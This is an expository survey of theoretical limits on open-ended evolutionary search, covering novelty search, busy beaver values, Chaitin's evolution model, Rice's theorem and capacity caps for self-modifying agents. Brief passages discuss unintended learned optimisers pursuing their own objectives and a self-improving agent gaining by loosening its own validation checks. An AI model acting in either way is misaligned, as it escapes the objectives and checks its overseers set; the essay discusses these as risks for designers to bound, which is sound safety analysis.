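# Upper Bounds on What Open-Ended Search Can Reach: Compute, Population, Program Length and Environment

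## Open-ended search and what an upper bound on it would say

Open-ended search is computer search that keeps producing new designs without converging on a fixed goal. The designs may be pictures, robot controllers, game-playing programs or pieces of mathematics. It is modelled on natural evolution, which produced flight and the human mind without having a target. Unlike ordinary optimisation, open-ended search has no measure of progress towards a goal, so nobody can list in advance the intermediate designs it will pass through.

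It may be possible to bound what an open-ended search can reach even if its path is unpredictable. No one can predict the route of a person who wanders about for an hour, but at walking pace they will stay within five or six kilometres of the start. Similarly, an upper bound on open-ended search would state that, for a given amount of compute, population size, genome length and environment, the search will not produce a program above a certain capability. (Capability here means the tasks a program can do at a stated level of reliability.) The difficulty is finding an equivalent of walking speed, a limit on how much capability a single step can add.

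### The search loop

The simplest version of the loop takes an existing design, called the parent, and varies it, for example by changing a few weights in a small neural network that steers a robot. It then runs the changed robot and scores its behavior. If the score is high enough, the design goes into an archive, a collection of past designs. The search then picks another parent and repeats the process. The genome is the encoded description that the search varies, and a trial is one candidate generated and scored.

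Open-ended search differs from other kinds of search in how it scores candidates. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compared conventional evolution with novelty search, in which a candidate scores well by behaving unlike anything before it. The experimenter first chooses a way to describe behaviour, such as the place where a robot in a maze ends up. The score of a candidate x is then its average distance from the k most similar behaviours on record. *NOVELEAT*, a later paper that combines novelty search with an objective, writes this as ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where the μᵢ are those k neighbours. A robot that hits a wall in a new place therefore scores better than one that stops a step from the exit, if fifty others have already stopped there.

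Lehman and Stanley tested this on maze navigation and two-legged walking, and novelty search did significantly better on both than a search that rewarded progress. The reason is what the field calls deception. Suppose a maze has a dead end close to the exit. Rewarding closeness draws the whole population into the dead end and keeps it there, because every way out begins with a move away from the exit. Under novelty search, behaviours that lead into the dead end soon stop being new, so they score lower and selection favours behaviours that lead elsewhere. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley argue that the more ambitious the objective, the less its gradient guides the search. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, repeats their example of trying to breed bacteria for intelligence by selecting the ones that do best on IQ tests. This fails because every score is the same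 until something about as clever as a child exists.

Two tasks are limited evidence, and how long novelty search takes on problems simple enough for proofs is a separate question. Clune doubts that novelty alone could reproduce the growth of complexity seen in living things, because organisms within a niche also compete to be good at something. He prefers "quality diversity" algorithms, which keep the best design found so far in each region of behaviour, such as the fastest tall thin robot and the fastest short fat one. A design bred for one region may turn out to be the best in another and replace the design kept there.

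Picbreeder shows that a search can reach a design by an unexpected route. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* describes this website, which Stanley built with his students at the University of Central Florida. It showed users 15 similar images, and when they clicked on the one they found most interesting, it replaced the display with variations on that image. In 2007 Stanley was playing with an image of an alien when it became a race car. Picbreeder's user guide recommends thinking about images in this way, with examples such as a moon that can become a sun if the shading inverts, or a letter C that can become a telephone. Researchers call such an intermediate design a stepping stone because it leads the search to a later, better design, which often looks nothing like it. Technology also develops this way. Clune points out that the microwave oven came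 out of radar, and that a programme to reward devices for heating food ever faster would not have led to it.

Woolley and Stanley tested this observation in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*. They set images that Picbreeder's users had already bred as targets for an automatic evolutionary search, which could not reproduce them at the same level of sophistication. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining* (2012) names a Butterfly and a Skull among these images. A route to the Skull therefore exists, since Picbreeder's users had bred it, but a search that measured closeness to the Skull did not find one.

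The comparison changes two things at once, though. Picbreeder's users had no target, but they also had human vision and a lifetime of seeing faces and butterflies. With every click they added some of this knowledge to the search. Knowledge that enters a search from outside is called imported information. The maze experiments involve no human selection, so they are cleaner evidence that dropping the objective helps by itself.

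### Definitions of open-endedness

Everyone in the field agrees roughly on what open-ended search looks like, and a bound needs something firmer. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define it relative to an observer who watches a system produce a sequence of artifacts and tries to predict the later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's expected error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

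- **Novelty.** For every t and every later T there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). A harder surprise is always on its way.
- **Learnability.** For every t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Seeing more of the history always helps.

Novelty and learnability each rule out cases that the other allows. A television that shows only static is learnable, but it stops being novel once the observer knows the statistics of the static. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary, unrelated channels, it stays novel but isn't learnable, because past channels don't help predict the next. Open-endedness also depends on the observer. A machine that designs aircraft can be open-ended for an engineering student, but incomprehensible to a mouse and no longer novel to an alien who knows all of aerospace.

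This definition allows a ceiling. Take ℓ(t, T) = 1 − t/T. For any fixed t the error rises with T, and for any fixed T it falls as t grows, so both conditions always hold, yet the error never reaches 1. Prediction error is also not the same as capability. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended, even though it plays only Go, because its successive versions kept finding strategies that were new to human players and that those players could learn from.

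They call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the two conditions only up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent that learned in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

Older definitions are stricter. Hughes and colleagues list four conditions that Soros and Stanley set in 2014, one of which is that the representation must not limit how complex an individual can become. Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, similarly requires a medium that permits a practically unlimited diversity of individuals. By these definitions, a system with a low built-in ceiling is not open-ended. That would make the question of bounds too easy and exclude nearly everything anyone has built, since by Taylor's own account most artificial evolutionary systems quickly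 settle into a state after which nothing qualitatively new appears. A computer with finite memory can hold only finitely many genomes, so every real search has some horizon, and the interesting question is what the search can do before reaching it.

### Why a designer would want a bound

Some researchers hope that open-ended search will go very far. Clune proposes "AI-generating algorithms", which would start from something simple and build up to general artificial intelligence, by which he means roughly AI as smart as people or smarter. They would search over network architectures, learning rules, and the environments in which the agents learn. The search over environments is the open-ended part, in which the algorithm would keep inventing challenges and solving them. Clune expects general intelligence to emerge eventually as the solution to one or several of these challenges. His main reason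 for confidence is that Darwinian evolution, a very simple procedure, has already produced the human mind, though it took an amount of computation he calls unfathomable.

One advantage he claims for this route is that nobody has to define or measure general intelligence beforehand, because people will recognise it when it appears. This helps those who want to produce general intelligence, but leaves those who want to avoid it without a warning. A designer who runs a much smaller search, to breed walking robots or scheduling programs, cannot measure how far the search is from something more general. Even without that measurement, an upper bound would let the designer say that a search of this size cannot produce general intelligence by accident.

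Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) state the worry more precisely in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A training process looks for a program that does well at some task, and the program it finds may itself be an optimiser, one that searches among possible actions for those that best serve its own objective. This can happen even if the programmers never intended it. Hubinger and colleagues add that the conditions under which it happens are very poorly understood, and they offer two ideas for thinking about them.

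*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the version published as a post, uses "algorithmic range" for how extensive a set of algorithms the search can find. (The paper uses "model capacity" instead.) A table that stores a separate answer for every input will never be an optimiser, however many entries it has, but a recurrent neural network might be, because it can carry results forward from step to step. Reachability is how hard it is for the search to get to a given algorithm. Most training methods move by small changes that improve the score, so a good program surrounded by bad ones may be out of reach even though the search space contains it. These methods need a path to the program on which nearly every step improves the score, and an optimiser may need a large part of its machinery in place before any of it does so.

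This form of reachability describes hill-climbing, so it gives false reassurance when used to bound open-ended search. An archive that keeps designs because they are different will hold many that score badly on any particular task, and scores along a path through them can fall for many steps before they rise. A proof that a hill-climber cannot reach some program therefore does not show that the program is out of reach for novelty search.

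### The four resources

A bound has to be a bound in terms of something. Four quantities are more or less under the designer's control.

Compute is the total number of operations the search performs, which equals the number of trials multiplied by the operations per trial. With compute fixed, a designer who doubles the length of every robot's test run can test only half as many robots.

Population size is how many candidates the search keeps and breeds from at one time. It matters separately from compute because a million trials can be ten candidates over 100,000 generations or 100,000 candidates over ten generations. The larger population holds many more unpromising designs in reserve, but with one change per generation, no line of descent is more than ten changes long.

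The third resource is the set of programs that the genome can express. Expressiveness is the range of behaviours that some genome in the search space can produce. It depends only partly on genome length, because a genome that encodes a lookup table can express only a lookup table, even with a billion entries.

The environment is everything that gives a candidate tasks, inputs and consequences, including other agents. Clune observes that no amount of self-play at Go or virtual soccer will produce an agent that drives a car or writes poetry, because those games contain no roads or readers. The evaluator is the procedure that scores candidates and so determines which ones the search keeps. It can similarly limit what the search reaches, because a better design has no advantage if it gets the same score as a worse one.

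Imported information does not fit neatly under any of these. A search that starts from a pretrained language model or a human-written program begins with knowledge produced by other people's work and computing, so a bound that counts only the search's own compute will be too low.

A search usually reaches one limit before the others, and this binding limit can be hard to identify. Hughes and colleagues attribute AdA's plateau to both the richness of its tasks and the size of its network, and cite results in which increasing either one let the agent handle a wider range of environments.

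### Absolute ceilings and budget ceilings

An absolute ceiling is a level that nothing in the search space exceeds, whatever the budget. In the simplest case, described by Hubinger and colleagues, a model's size puts a hard limit on the complexity of the functions it can represent. The environment can also impose a ceiling. POET, an algorithm that Clune and others developed, evolves obstacle courses together with the simulated robots that cross them. The numbers that describe a course can encode rough ground, gaps and tree stumps of various sizes, but not a door, a lake or a game of chess. Once the robots can cross every terrain these numbers can describe, more compute brings no further progress.

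A budget ceiling is a level that the search is unlikely to exceed within a stated amount of compute. Lifting an absolute ceiling can leave a budget ceiling in its place. To address POET's narrowness, Clune proposes letting neural networks generate the environments, since they could in principle produce any learning environment. That would lift the absolute ceiling, but he warns that the resulting space may be too vast to search, in which case a budget ceiling would limit the search instead.

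The ceiling that a budget places on a search depends on the language in which the search writes its candidates. In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) consider the length of the shortest solution to a task that a search can discover within a budget B, and set it to infinity if the search discovers none. Adding one building block to the language can make this length finite for some tasks without changing B, because a solution that took two hundred symbols in the old language may take five in the new one. DreamCoder, a system they mention, extends its own language within a narrow field. It solves programming tasks, stores recurring fragments of the solutions as library functions, and uses the larger library on later tasks. A ceiling calculated for its starting language would therefore be out of date before the run ended.

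People can also shift the ceiling from outside the search by developing more efficient methods. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance has been falling by a factor of about three to six a year. After five years at that rate, reaching the same level would take between 1/243 and about 1/7,800 of the compute it takes today. Those estimates come from conventionally engineered models on known benchmarks, and open-ended search may improve faster or slower. Still, a ceiling for a given compute budget should be dated and should describe the method it assumes.

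### A bound on capability is a bound on cost

An upper bound on the capability that search can reach with a given budget is equivalent to a lower bound on the budget needed to reach a given capability. Fix a class of searches and a probability large enough to worry about, say one per cent. Let C(k) be the smallest budget at which some search in the class reaches level k or higher with at least that probability, and let K(B) be the highest level that any of them reaches with at least that probability on budget B. Then K(B) < k exactly when C(k) > B.

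Rewriting the bound this way shows what evidence could settle whether it holds. If someone demonstrates a search in the class that reliably reaches k using less than B, the bound is false. Evolution is a demonstration of this sort. It produced human intelligence, so any proposed ceiling that puts human-level intelligence out of reach of an evolutionary search with the same resources must be wrong. The resources evolution used are an upper limit on what was needed, but this doesn't show how much less might have been enough.

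Failure is far weaker evidence. If a hundred independent runs of a search all fall short of k, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident that a single run succeeds less than about three per cent of the time. That result applies only to the search that was run, with its particular evaluator, budget and way of making variations. The lower bound requires every search in the class to fail, including those nobody has thought of. An observer who had watched only progress-rewarding search in a deceptive maze could have concluded that the exit was beyond the budget, when a search with a different scoring rule could reach it. The Skull in Picbreeder is a similar example, with the reservation about human eyes. Nobody can establish the lower bound by checking the search space one program at a time, because no general procedure decides what an arbitrary program will eventually do.

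### Complexity and capability

Most of the available mathematical results limit how complex an object a search can produce, but the designer wants to know what the object can do. Complexity is usually measured by description length, the length of the shortest program that produces the object. A one-line program can print a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1, so their description length is tiny. If coin tosses determine each 0 or 1 instead, the description length is almost certainly about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list itself will reproduce it.

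A program that contains that list of coin tosses, reads it from beginning to end and then stops is very complex by this measure, but it does nothing useful.

Hubinger and colleagues give an example of the opposite. Suppose the task is to solve one long, complicated maze. A program that lists every turn has to be long and works only in that maze. A general pathfinding method, which tries the corridors in order and records where it has been, fits in a few lines and solves every maze of that kind. They conclude that a search favouring short programs might find the general method even if its training environment contained only one maze.

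A cap on genome length that is tight enough to exclude the list of turns therefore still allows the path-finder, and may even push the search towards it. The path-finder needs more running time in each trial, though, because it must work out a route afresh for every maze, while the list of turns already contains one. Hubinger and colleagues accordingly expect a penalty on length to favour programs that optimise and a penalty on running time to discourage them. On that reasoning, a designer who wants to keep a search from finding a general problem-solver by accident would do better to limit each candidate's running time than its genome length.

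## Theory: program length and computability

### Unpredictable paths and predictable limits

An upper bound is a claim that a search will never reach certain designs. Such claims are harder to establish than claims that it will reach a design, and Day (2011), in *Computability, Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem, and an Inherent Limit*, proved a theorem about the difference. He assumes that a forecaster has a perfect model of evolution, which computes each generation exactly from the previous one, and asks whether the 1918 influenza strain will ever cause another pandemic. If only a few strains were possible, the forecaster could run the model until it settled down or began to repeat itself, then check whether the 1918 strain had appeared. But the smallest of the virus's eight genome segments alone has about 4⁸⁰⁰ possible versions. Day therefore treats the number of possible states as infinite,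 and calls evolution open-ended if it never returns to an earlier state. The forecaster can still confirm that the strain returns by running the model until it does, but a million generations without the strain don't show that it will never return.

By Day's theorem, a procedure that answers this question for every possible state exists if and only if evolution is progressive, meaning that under some computable numbering of the states, the number rises at every step. Given such a numbering, the forecaster runs the model until it passes the number of the state in question. If that state hasn't appeared by then, it never will. The proof of the converse uses the procedure to build such a numbering, giving even numbers to the states that evolution visits, in order of visit, and odd numbers to all other states. Familiar quantities such as entropy don't provide the numbering, because many different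 populations share the same entropy and evolution can move among them without changing it.

Day's theorem rules out only a single procedure that works for every state, so particular questions can still be answered. For example, a process could run all computer programs side by side and, whenever one stops, write down twice that program's number in the list. No procedure can decide in general which even numbers will appear, because that would mean deciding which programs stop. But the process only writes even numbers, so no odd number will ever appear. An upper bound is likewise a claim that certain things will never appear. The theorem also assumes unlimited time. Anyone can find out whether a search reaches a given design within a million trials by running them, although this takes as much computation as the search itself.

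Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for predictable features in systems that may be computationally irreducible, which means that the only way to learn the state after a million steps is to compute a million steps. They worked with the simplest cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, and some appear to be irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks, kept only part of the information about each block, and looked for another rule that the blocks would follow exactly, whatever the starting row.

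Israeli and Goldenfeld succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. If an observer divides the row into blocks of three and records only whether all three cells are 1, the blocks follow the much simpler rule 128, in which a block keeps its 1 only if both neighbouring blocks also have a 1. But nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. As far as they knew, the only rule with such a proof was rule 110, which can carry out any computation a computer can. The simple description they found for rule 110 is close to trivial. It shows that the rule never produces the pattern 01010, although the starting row may contain it. Even so, this permanently limits which states an unpredictable process can reach.

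Physics depends on the same kind of simplification. In a discussion of this result, *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the roughly 10²⁵ air molecules in an office. Nobody can follow one of them through more than a few collisions, but the air pressure in the room is easy to predict. Doing the same for open-ended search would require a coarse description that tracks capability and follows a simple rule of its own. There is no set method for finding one. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried block sizes and descriptions one after another, and they don't know whether their 16 failures come from limited computing power or from something deeper.

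### What a finite genome excludes

Genome length is the easiest coarse description to work with. A genome of n bits can encode at most 2ⁿ designs, so for any scoring function, no search over these genomes can exceed the highest score among those designs.

A limit on genome length excludes nearly all conceivable behaviour. A robot with ten on-off sensors and one on-off motor has 1,024 possible sensor readings, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways of responding to them. A genome of 100 bits can express at most 2¹⁰⁰ of these, or one in 2⁹²⁴. However, almost all the excluded controllers are useless, patternless tables of responses. A controller that drives until the front sensor switches on and then stops has a very short description, and a sensible 100-bit encoding will include it. Counting therefore shows how many behaviours are out of reach, but not whether any of them would have been useful.

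The length of the search program sets another limit. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) observes that a search using a pseudo-random number generator cannot output a program more complex than the search program itself. Such a generator is a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long series of numbers that look random. The search program, its simulated environment and the seed therefore determine every design the search will ever make. Specifying the design made at trial t takes only these and the number t, which adds about log₂ t bits, or 40 bits for the trillionth trial. If the search program, environment and seed take up 100 kilobytes (800,000 bits), no design in the first trillion trials has a description length much above 800,040 bits. Each bit of data from outside the computer, including true random numbers, raises the limit by one bit.

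This limit on complexity hardly restricts capability, because a program of a few lines can list all possible programs in order of length and will eventually list every capable one.

### The busy beaver function

When the genome is written in a universal language, one that can express any computation, the best design of a given length can exist without anyone being able to find it or say how good it is. Running time is the clearest example. A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer, with a tape of cells and a fixed number of internal states. At each step it reads a cell, writes a 0 or a 1, moves one cell left or right and enters its next state, until it halts. The busy beaver function S(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine can take before halting, if it starts on a tape of zeros.

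There are finitely many machines with n states, so S(n) exists for every n. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that the fifth is 47,176,870. The sixth is larger than a tower of twos (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. A sixth state adds only a few bits to the machine's description, so a short genome puts no practical limit on how long a program can run before it stops.

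No program computes S(n) for every n. If one did, a user could decide whether any machine halts by running that machine for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that will never stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for all machines, a result called the undecidability of the halting problem.

Individual values can still be determined, but the fifth shows how much harder it is to prove an upper bound than to find a record. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. The proof that no five-state machine that halts runs longer was finished only in 2024, and it had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. Blanchard and colleagues did most of this with "deciders", programs that each recognise some family of machines. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs, including one that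 enters its endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps.

With slightly longer programs, the task involves famous open problems. Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A machine with 25 states, which fits in 50 bytes, checks the even numbers one by one and halts if it finds a counterexample. Proving the value of S(25) would therefore require settling the conjecture. A machine with 748 states, or about two kilobytes, halts only if the standard axioms of mathematics contradict each other. If the axioms are consistent, they cannot prove the value of S(748).

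In a search over two-kilobyte programs, halting time therefore has an upper limit that mathematicians cannot calculate from their usual axioms. Knowing this limit would not help a designer, because any real search runs out of compute far below it.

### Chaitin's model of evolving programs

In *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity*, Chaitin (2010) used a close relative of this function to study how quickly evolution can gain information. In his model, an organism is a program that outputs a whole number and stops, and a larger number means higher fitness. BB(N) is the largest number that any program of at most N bits can output. Abrahão, Wehmuth and Ziviani (2020) point out in *Emergence of complex data from simple local rules in a network game* that a program needs about N bits to output BB(N). An organism that reaches this fitness has therefore gained about N bits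 of information.

A mutation in this model can be any program that takes the current organism as input and outputs a new one. A mutation n bits long has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so simple changes are more common than elaborate ones. The model has only one organism at a time, and a fitter mutant replaces it. Chaitin compares three ways of choosing the mutations.

**Exhaustive search** takes about 2ᴺ mutations. One mutation, about N bits long, replaces the current organism with the winning program. Random choice produces that mutation about once in 2ᴺ tries, and earlier progress does not improve the odds.

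**Designed evolution**, in which someone picks the mutations in the best order Chaitin could find, takes about N mutations. His method uses a number called Ω, the probability that a program chosen by tossing coins will halt. The first N binary digits of Ω are enough to compute a number about as large as BB(N). Each organism holds an estimate of Ω that is slightly too low, and the better the estimate, the larger the number it outputs. The mutation M₁ adds 1/2 to the estimate, M₂ adds 1/4, M₃ adds 1/8, and so on. If the new estimate overshoots Ω, the mutant never halts and the search keeps the old organism, so each mutation settles one more digit whether or not it is kept.

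**Cumulative evolution** draws the same mutations at random and takes roughly N² tries. To specify Mₖ, a mutation program must contain the number k, which takes a little over log₂ k bits. Mₖ therefore turns up about once in k tries, or slightly less often. Waiting for M₁, then M₂, and so on through the Nth mutation takes about 1 + 2 + … + N tries, or about N²/2. The extra bits needed to encode k add logarithmic factors, so *On Quantum Effects in a Theory of Biological Evolution* (2011) places the growth between quadratic and cubic.

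For N = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, these come to about 10³⁰, 100 and 10,000 mutations. With 10,000 mutations, cumulative evolution would yield about 100 bits. An estimate based only on the size of the search space would be about 13 bits, since 2¹³ is about 8,000.

Chaitin's model, however, assumes an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether a program will ever halt. The search needs it to find out whether a mutant has overshot, and also because a mutation may itself run forever. Felipe Abrahão later proved a version without an oracle, in which both organisms and mutations have time limits. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) summarises his result that the expected number of mutations needed to gain n bits is at most of the order of n²(log n)². The growth rate therefore still holds on ordinary computers, although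 the bits now measure complexity relative to a time limit.

The model still doesn't give a ceiling on what a given budget can reach, because N² is a time by which evolution will probably have succeeded, not a time before which it will probably fail. Chaitin regrets that he cannot show that random evolution is slower than designed evolution, and he leaves open whether a cleverer designer could take less time than N. He also allows a broader range of mutations than in his earlier work, where a mutation could only change, insert or delete neighbouring bits and he could not prove that evolution would be cumulative at all.

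### Decidability and the growth of complexity

Chaitin's organisms can improve forever because an oracle guides them. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, studied systems in which every step is computable and a program can also work out when the system is well adapted. They call a state adapted if a short program can reconstruct the environment from it. In their example, an organism must find food on a grid, and it is adapted if a short program can compute the food's coordinates from its genome.

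Description length would be a poor measure of progress, because a list of coin tosses scores highest. The three measures used instead give low scores to both very regular and random objects. Sophistication splits a near-shortest description of an object into a program that captures its pattern and data that fill in the rest, and measures only the program's length. Coarse sophistication does the same, but replaces the arbitrary choice of what counts as "near-shortest" with a penalty for extra length. Busy beaver logical depth measures how long a near-shortest program takes to produce the object, on a scale set by the busy beaver function.

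They call a system strongly open-ended if its complexity keeps reaching new highs and never falls back by much. They prove that if a system is strongly open-ended by these measures, no program can compute the list of times at which it is adapted. If a program can compute that list, the complexity of the adapted states repeatedly drops to about log log i, where i is the position in the list. For the trillionth adapted state, log₂ log₂ i is only a little over 5, though the bound also includes a constant that depends on the system.

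The argument is similar to the one about the search program and its seed. Suppose a program computes the time of the i-th adapted state. That program, the rules of the system and i are enough to reconstruct the state. Only i changes from state to state, and most numbers have no pattern. When i has no pattern, it counts as leftover data, so the state has no more structure than the program and rules. The log log term comes from encoding i.

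Hernández-Orozco and colleagues describe this as an absolute limit on the stable growth of complexity. The word "stable" matters because the theorem limits only the low points to which the system keeps returning. Between them, the system may pass through states of any complexity, although no program can produce an endless list of adapted states whose complexity grows in a stable way. The theorem therefore doesn't give a designer an upper bound, which would require a limit on the high points.

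The theorem also assumes a system that has infinitely many possible states and never repeats one, as López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues note in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025), which builds on the theorem. A search on a real computer has finitely many states and, without outside input, must eventually repeat one. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conjecture that a similar limit holds for every adequate measure of complexity, but they mention that Charles Bennett's proposed method for generating "deep" strings may contradict this. Their example of a strongly open-ended system is a version of Chaitin's model, which no computer can run.

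Even a limit on the high points would not imply a limit on capability. Any object with a short description scores low on all three measures, and some capable programs have short descriptions, such as the general path-finder for mazes.

### Predictors that can learn everything

Program length does directly limit one capability, the ability to learn every pattern up to a given complexity. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) considered programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, and Legg allowed it unlimited time and data. He proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of description length up to n must itself have a description length of at least about n.

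The proof takes any predictor and constructs a sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every digit. Each digit is the opposite of what the predictor outputs after seeing the earlier digits. The predictor plus an instruction to reverse its answers is a short description of the whole sequence, so every predictor fails on some sequence that is barely more complex than itself. Legg also showed that this limit is nearly exact, since some predictor of length about n + 2 log₂ n learns all sequences up to complexity n. The construction still works if the measure of complexity takes running time or memory into account, because reversing a digit takes very little of either.

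Genome length sets an absolute limit on what a predictor can learn. If the fixed overhead of the language is small, no genome of 10,000 bits can encode a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity 20,000. More training doesn't help, because the limit holds even with unlimited data.

The theorem excludes much less than this suggests, however, because of the word "every". Legg points out that a trivial predictor that always answers 0 will learn a sequence that starts with a billion coin tosses and continues with zeros forever, even though the sequence has an enormous description length. A slightly longer predictor can learn any sequence that repeats a block, however long and random the block is. A short program can therefore learn a great many sequences far more complex than itself. It is only certain to fail on some others, such as the one built to contradict it. Weather records and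 stock prices are not constructed from a predictor's own source code, so the theorem doesn't show that a short program would predict them badly. (A rival that had read the program's code could behave this way.)

### Testing a search space for dangerous programs

If length doesn't keep dangerous programs out of a search space, a designer might try to detect them with a test. The main theoretical obstacle is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It applies to any property of what a program does, as opposed to how its text is written, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property.

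Suppose a designer had a perfect test for whether a program will ever issue a forbidden command, such as one that erases a disk. The designer could write a program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and issues the command if it finds one. This program will issue the command only if the conjecture is false, so the test would settle a question that has been open since 1742. If the designer replaced the Goldbach search with any other program, followed by the forbidden command, the test would reveal whether that program halts. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program.

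The theorem applies to tests that must answer correctly every time. A test that may also answer "don't know" can still decide many cases. In the busy beaver proof, such tests, together with 13 individual proofs, settled more than 181 million machines. A cautious search can discard every program that gets a "don't know", but it will then throw away harmless programs too, and a more capable program may well be harder to analyse.

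Time limits remove the obstacle in principle. If each program must stop after T steps and receives an input of m bits, a tester can run it on all 2ᵐ inputs. This makes the question decidable, but the test can take far too long. With inputs of only 100 bits and a limit of a million steps, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40 billion years to check a single program. Shortcuts exist for particular programs, but whether there is a fast method for all programs of this kind is a form of the P versus NP problem, which remains unsolved. Testing a random sample of inputs is fast, but it will almost certainly miss a program that misbehaves on only one input. An exhaustive check also covers only the first T steps, so it no longer applies if someone later lets the program run longer.

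### Capacity caps on self-modifying agents

A cap on length or running time is of little use if the system can change it. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) studied when learning remains reliable in agents that edit their own learning process, for example by adding a memory, rewriting code or switching to a larger model. An edit may improve the agent's score on the data at hand while making that score a worse guide to performance on new data.

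Wang and colleagues measure the capacity of a family of predictors by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. They combine all the predictors that the agent could reach through its own edits into one family. They prove that a guarantee on learning from a finite sample can hold for every possible source of data if and only if this combined family has a finite VC dimension. A search with a fixed n-bit genome always meets this condition, because the genome can encode at most 2ⁿ programs, and labelling n + 1 examples in every way would take 2ⁿ⁺¹.

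An agent that keeps enlarging its own model might not meet this condition. Wang and colleagues give the example of a learner that separates positive from negative examples with a polynomial and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its score. Each increase seems justified, but without a cap on the degree, the learner's capacity can grow without limit. Their remedy, Two-Gate, accepts an edit only if the error on separate validation data falls by more than a set margin and the new predictors all belong to a family whose capacity was capped in advance.

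With high probability, every accepted edit then reduces the true error by at least a fixed amount τ, which limits the number of accepted edits. For example, an agent that starts with an error of 30 per cent can make at most 25 accepted edits if the best predictor in the capped family has an error of 5 per cent and τ is one percentage point. The number of validation examples needed grows with the cap, and is of the order of 100 million for a capacity of one million and a sampling error of 0.1. The agent must also be unable to alter the checks, or it could gain by loosening them.

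These results assume that all examples come independently from one fixed source. An open-ended search that generates its own environments breaks this assumption, because later tasks depend on what earlier agents could do. Wang and colleagues also count examples but not running time.

The cap limits how far a measured score can differ from true performance, but not how good that performance can be. For example, a family with a single member has a VC dimension of zero, the lowest possible, yet that member could be a perfect chess player. An agent that exceeds the cap loses the guarantee, but its next edit may still make it more capable.

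## Theory: number of trials and strength of selection

### Blind search

A genome's length limits what a search could find with unlimited time. Real searches stop much earlier, and the simplest limit on them is the number of trials they can run.

Suppose a search draws every candidate at random from the same distribution and ignores the scores of earlier ones. Call the programs at or above some level of capability the target, and let p be the target's density, the probability that a single draw lands in it. The probability that at least one of M draws lands in the target is at most Mp, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. With a trillion draws (about 2⁴⁰) and a density of 2⁻⁶⁰, the probability of reaching the target is at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

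This bound fails as soon as the search uses its scores. Suppose a safe has ten dials with ten digits each, and only one of the 10¹⁰ settings opens it. A thief who learns only that each failed setting is wrong needs about five billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the thief can set the dials one at a time and needs at most 100 attempts. After five clicks, one in 100,000 of the remaining settings opens the safe, so p is 100,000 times as large as it was at the start, whereas the blind-search bound assumes that p is constant.

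### Counting feedback histories

A weaker bound still holds for searches that learn from their scores. Suppose the evaluator gives every candidate one of k possible scores, and the search has drawn any random numbers it needs in advance. Its first candidate is then fixed. The second can depend only on the first score, so it has at most k possibilities. The third has at most k², and so on. Across all possible sequences of scores, a search with M trials can try at most 1 + k + k² + … + kᴹ⁻¹ different candidates, which is less than kᴹ.

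If the search starts with no knowledge of where the target lies, each of these candidates has probability p of being in it, and the search succeeds with probability less than kᴹp. This bound grows exponentially with the number of trials, whereas the bound for blind search grows linearly. Finding the target takes about log₂(1/p) bits of information, and each trial provides at most log₂ k bits.

*Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) surveys the general theory that Droste, Jansen and Wegener built on this kind of argument. A black-box algorithm learns about a problem only by submitting candidates and receiving their scores. The black-box complexity of a class of problems is the expected number of trials that the best such algorithm needs on the hardest problem in the class. If any of |S| candidates could be the single best one, and each trial can return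 at most k different scores, the complexity is at least log_k |S| − 1. This bound also applies to searches with populations and archives, because a black-box algorithm may remember every candidate it has tried.

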